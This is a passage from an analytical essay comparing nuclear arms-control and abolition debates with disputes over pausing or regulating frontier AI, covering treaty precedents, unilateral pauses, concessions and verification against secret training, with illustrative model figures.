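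Alexander answered that he wanted a bargain first and had refused only to demand surrender if bargaining failed. In his reply, partly reprinted in Ben Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), he compared the careful companies to Ukraine's army and to a country that keeps its nuclear weapons while its enemies have them. Pace instead imagined a group of citizens who arm themselves to overthrow the Mexican government before drug cartels can, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. He asks why the government should treat these citizens any better than the cartels.

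Unlike Alexander's comparisons, Pace's includes the risk that a careful company's own model causes the catastrophe. Ukraine's army doesn't threaten to destroy Ukraine by accident. But disbanding the citizens' militia would leave the cartels armed. Pace's story assumes a government strong enough to stop both groups, and Plan A would have to create one.

Amodei denies that Anthropic is following anything like Plan C. He wrote in November that his strategy, a "Race to the Top", means setting an example that competitors feel pressure to copy, not building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits that this works better from the lead and that staying in the lead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that a company in that position is both setting an example and racing to build safe AI first. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country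 and company joined. Alexander has said he would want such a pause. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states would not apply to it, but his other two reasons for rejecting a pause still would.

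## How well does the nuclear comparison fit the AI dispute?

Alexander's comparison with a nuclear-armed country is one of many. Writers on all sides of the AI dispute borrow from nuclear history and often draw opposite lessons from the same treaty. Most compare the two technologies. Whether the dispute between abolitionists and arms controllers has a counterpart in AI is a narrower question, and the answer varies by argument.

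### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, then checked their reference lists for more. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. She excluded works that did not engage closely with a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations, and works that proposed only to extend existing law to uses such as AI weapons.

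The works fell into four groups: early attempts to control a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Many discussed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but most of those stressed the model's limits. Hatz found that authors used nuclear history mainly for its vocabulary, for warnings about what fails, and as a precedent for proposals as bold as the Baruch Plan. She argues that none of these uses requires the technologies to be very similar, so listing the differences between the technologies does not discredit these uses.

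She is right about warnings, since a policy that failed for nuclear weapons may also fail for AI, and knowing why it failed is useful. But her selection rules favour her conclusion, because someone who thinks nuclear history has nothing to teach AI regulators is unlikely to write a paper full of recommendations drawn from it. The review also describes how authors use the analogy but doesn't test whether their lessons are correct, and none of its four groups is about the choice between abolition and arms control.

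### The same treaties, opposite lessons

ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* (2024) treats the Baruch Plan as the alternative that the world passed up, and calls for an ambitious international body for AI. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues read the plan as a warning. In their view, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and AI rivals would reject a similar deal. A halt that froze the American lead would invite the same complaint from Beijing.

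ControlAI also credits the SALT talks with helping to slow the arms race. The world's stockpile kept growing until 1986, so any slowing was modest. SALT is a better precedent for verification, which the group also mentions.

The journalist Sebastian Mallaby has called for an AI equivalent of the NPT. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* replies that the main argument against such a treaty is the NPT's record, because four more countries have acquired the bomb since it began. But three of the four, India, Israel and Pakistan, never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test. The article's stronger point is that many American allies stopped short of a bomb because they expected the United States to defend them. It is hard to see what similar promise Washington could make to a country that gave up advanced AI.

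Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think the differences outweigh the similarities. Many firms develop AI, and its advantages do not level off as those of a nuclear arsenal do. They conclude that governments should mostly restrict behaviour, as the superpowers did when they agreed on rules for encounters between their warships. They also observe that very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. If a future model were dangerous enough, this would be a reason not to train it.

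### Five comparisons

| Question | Nuclear case | AI counterpart | Fit | Origin of the parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does regulation legitimate what it regulates? | NPT, SALT I | Scaling policies | Good, but the effect is unproven in both | Inference |
| Can a mutual halt hold the middle ground? | The Nuclear Freeze | A US–Chinese slowdown | Partial, because the positions shift | Published for arms control, inference for the Freeze |
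| Does stopping alone persuade rivals? | British unilateralism, the 1991 withdrawals | A pause by one company or country | Poor for Britain, better for 1991 | Published in general terms, inference for these cases |
| Do concessions speed up what is regulated? | The 1963 test ban, New START | Bargains over AI laws | Too early to tell | Inference |
| Can an agreement survive breakout? | Hidden or rebuilt bombs | Secret training | Good, but time has the opposite effect | Published, except for the effect of time |

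### Does regulation legitimate AI development?

Nuclear arsenals that the NPT never approved have lasted as well as the five it permits, which weakens the charge that the treaty helps sustain arsenals by legitimizing them. OpenAI released GPT-4 six months before any company had a scaling policy, so developers did not need one to build large models. This weakens the similar charge against scaling policies.

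Approval may still matter more in AI. A government can keep a bomb that many of its citizens dislike, but an AI company has to keep attracting investors, customers and staff. A policy that reassures them could do more to support AI development than the NPT did to support nuclear weapons, though nobody has measured this effect.

McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, emphasises instead that the NPT stigmatises governments that consider building a bomb, and argues that a similar treaty could stigmatise the most dangerous kinds of AI. The NPT may both stigmatise and legitimise nuclear weapons, since it discourages new owners through shame but tolerates five existing ones. An AI treaty that stopped every developer at the same threshold would have no permitted owners, so it would be less open to the charge that it legitimises dangerous AI.

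### Can a mutual halt hold the middle ground?

The most detailed candidate for a middle position is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario also called Plan A. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as essentially an arms control deal in which the United States and China regulate frontier AI together, so that neither has to worry about the other cutting corners. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's recommendation of a "verified slowdown". In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) writes that in the scenario the two countries make their deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. The group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, distanced it from degrowth, much as Randall Forsberg had distanced herself from unilateralism, telling Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers."

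But the positions in the two disputes don't line up exactly. Forsberg's freeze was a compromise because it left existing weapons in place, while abolitionists wanted them gone. MIRI's draft treaty would also leave existing AI systems in use and stop the training of stronger ones. So the people who look most like abolitionists in the AI dispute are asking for something close to a freeze. The compromise position on AI is a slowdown, which is closer to arms control than the nuclear freeze was.

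The University of Notre Dame (2025) credits the freeze and disarmament campaigns with helping to end the arms race. The Freeze won public support, but Congress weakened the wording of the resolution until members could vote for both it and new missiles. "Pacing the frontier" may be as easy to weaken, since Amodei's rivals endorsed the phrase without committing to any particular pace.

The Freeze would have done more good before missiles became accurate than after, and timing matters at least as much for AI. In the MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to stop AI development before AI can automate AI research, much earlier than Plan A would pause. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would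 have to control its use as well as the training of new models.

### Does stopping alone persuade rivals?

British unilateralism is a poor guide to what would happen if the leading AI developer paused, though it seems to support Free Beacon's conclusion that "unilateral disarmament does not work." Moscow had little to gain from the removal of a few British bombers, whereas companies behind the AI frontier learn from the leader. If the leader stops, they have less to copy and may slow down, whether or not its example impresses them.

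Gan models this with a follower six months behind the leader. If the leader halts, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because at the start 81% of its progress comes from the leader's work. Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project and calculated the 81% from it, so his model explains how a pause could gain a year but doesn't show that it would. Scher and colleagues expect an American pause to gain only about six months.

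McNamara recommends persuading rivals through Charles Osgood's method of small, announced steps, which Erich Fromm championed in 1960. He suggests that the European Union might go first. But the EU is well behind in AI, so its restraint might matter as little to the leaders as Britain's would have mattered to Moscow. Geoffrey Irving's proposal, in which a leading company pauses and resumes if nobody follows, is closer to Osgood's method. The best nuclear precedent is the American withdrawal of short-range weapons in 1991, which Gorbachev matched eight days later. However, both governments had more weapons than they needed, while no leading AI company thinks it has surplus capability.

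An American law that doesn't bind China is also a unilateral measure, and in Gan's model, the effect of such a measure depends on its type. One rule he tests makes researchers use an older AI model to develop new ones, much as Amodei's proposed waiting period would. If the rival is ignored, the rule lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe from 75% to 68%. But with the rival racing, it raises the global chance of a catastrophe from 80% to 87%, because it slows the leader late in development, when the systems are most dangerous, and the rival catches up. A complete 12-month pause by the leader, with safety research continuing, lowers the global chance to 29%, almost as low as the 27% from a mutual pause of the same length.

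These figures are illustrative, and they rest on the strong assumption that the danger ends for everyone once the first country reaches the most advanced stage in the model. Still, they show how a moderate rule could be worse than either racing or stopping, a possibility that supporters of incremental regulation rarely discuss.

### Do concessions speed up what is regulated?

Kennedy, Nixon and Obama all promised money or support for weapons programmes to get a treaty accepted at home. American nuclear testing increased after Kennedy's bargain. Reagan's response to the Freeze was similar. Inkstick's *Strangelove Days* describes it as a combination of missile defence and arms talks.

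The nearest AI counterpart is the industry's draft bill of October 2026, which would have created a narrow federal power in return for overriding some state laws. The bill would have removed restrictions on developers but not funded faster development. The American armed services needed Congress to fund their weapons, but AI companies can raise money from investors, so they are more likely to ask legislators for legal permission than for money.

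Amodei's plan to deny China chips might win support for regulation from people who fear losing the race, but it also gives China a reason to build its own chip industry and to distrust any later offer of a joint slowdown. No AI law has yet produced a bargain as clear as New START's, so for now nuclear history is only a guide to what to watch for.

### Can an AI agreement survive breakout?

The fear of cheating carries over from nuclear weapons to AI more directly than the other arguments do, but time has the opposite effect. After nuclear disarmament, a state would need longer to rebuild a bomb with each passing year, as its designers' skills faded. During an AI pause, computing power would keep growing unless the agreement limited that too, so a secret project could catch up faster each year.

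Gan applies this to an agreement under which both countries have paused and the follower starts training in secret. The leader has to find out before the follower overtakes it. Better monitoring makes this more likely but costs more, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. With the costs and benefits Gan chose, the countries would pay for monitoring that takes 18 months on average to uncover a secret project, but not for anything faster. The table shows how quickly monitoring must uncover a project for deterrence to work.

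| Months into the pause | Months a secret project needs to overtake | Slowest average detection time that still deters (months) | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31.3 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 18.5 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15.0 | No |

The average detection time can be longer than the time needed to overtake because, with these payoffs, a 32% chance of getting caught is enough to deter cheating. The agreement fails after 18.9 months. It lasts 25.5 months if both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, and 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. All three periods are shorter than the five years Plan A's pause is supposed to last. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can overtake in 4.4 months from the start, and no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost. The payoffs are invented,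 and changing them would change the dates but not the direction of the effect.

A halt could slow this clock by limiting the growth of computing power as well as its use. A pause that lets data centres keep expanding resembles a freeze on warheads that lets both sides keep making plutonium. Forsberg's proposal would have stopped plutonium production too. Scher and colleagues would put chips under inspection but keep them in use. They acknowledge that this shortens breakout time, and that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them. The choice between scrapping chips and inspecting them resembles the one between abolition and Michael Mazarr's virtual arsenals, which would have kept the components of nuclear weapons ready for assembly.

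They would also restrict research, because better methods reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by about two-thirds a year. After a little over four years at that rate, a model that now needs 100 times the treaty's limit could be trained within the limit.

Deterring a cheat also requires a believable response. In Jonathan Schell's weaponless world, the response was to rearm, which would at least restore the victim's deterrent. In Gan's model, the response is to restart AI development, which adds a second dangerous project to the first. When he uses the scenario's own high estimates of risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart during the first six months of the pause. Its threat to restart then isn't believable, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating. People who think a race would probably kill everyone therefore can't rely on the threat to resume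 it. The MIRI draft relies instead on sanctions and, if necessary, on other means of disrupting a rogue project. That raises the old nuclear question of who would enforce the rules against a great power.

### A stock and a process

Nuclear abolition would remove existing weapons that many governments believe keep them safe, whereas a halt to frontier AI would prevent systems that do not exist yet. Arms control can try to stabilize a stock of weapons, while a scaling policy governs a process that keeps producing more capable systems.

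Gan's formula for the monthly danger from AI makes the difference clearer:

danger = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger from systems at the present level of capability, k × speed is the danger from training stronger ones, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. In his calibration, a year of safety research cuts the danger at any later level of capability by about 64%.

Gan does not apply the formula to nuclear weapons, but for a fixed arsenal only the first term, h, would remain. Arms controllers try to reduce h, while abolitionists want to bring it close to zero. A halt in AI sets the speed to zero but leaves the danger from existing systems. A scaling policy lets capability rise, which can increase h as well, so it works only if safety knowledge grows fast enough to compensate.

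Superintelligence does not exist yet, which strengthens the case for a halt in two ways. First, arms controllers can point to decades in which fairly stable nuclear forces did not lead to nuclear war, but supporters of scaling policies have no such record, because each generation of models is new. Second, several of the strongest objections to nuclear abolition don't apply, because no ally depends on superintelligence for its defence and no government could have hidden one before inspectors arrived.

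The difference also deprives the halt camp of an advantage abolitionists had. Klyman and Piliero note that governments built nuclear controls after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while AI has not yet caused mass deaths. Governments that agreed to a halt would give up large expected benefits, including medical ones, because of a forecast, and they would do so for nothing if the forecast were wrong.

The comparison is weaker for both sides because nuclear arsenals already exist, while the AI systems in dispute have not been built. The abolitionists' failure to remove existing arsenals is weak evidence about whether governments could agree not to build something new, and the successes of arms control are weak evidence about whether scaling policies will work. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a closer precedent for a halt, because the superpowers agreed to ban nuclear weapons from orbit before either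 had stationed any there. But neither had much use for nuclear weapons in orbit, whereas many companies and governments want more capable AI.

A ban on bombs in orbit can also last forever, while most proposed halts to AI development are meant to end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed START, the NPT, the TPNW and other agreements, and found none that sets conditions for ending for all parties once its purpose has been met. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when development can safely resume. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

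Evan Hubinger argued in 2023 that anyone who wants a pause needs a condition for ending it. Finke's organisation would have to write that condition while companies pressed it to let them restart. It would have to decide whether development could go ahead, as a developer must before each new model under a scaling policy, though it would have had longer to decide.
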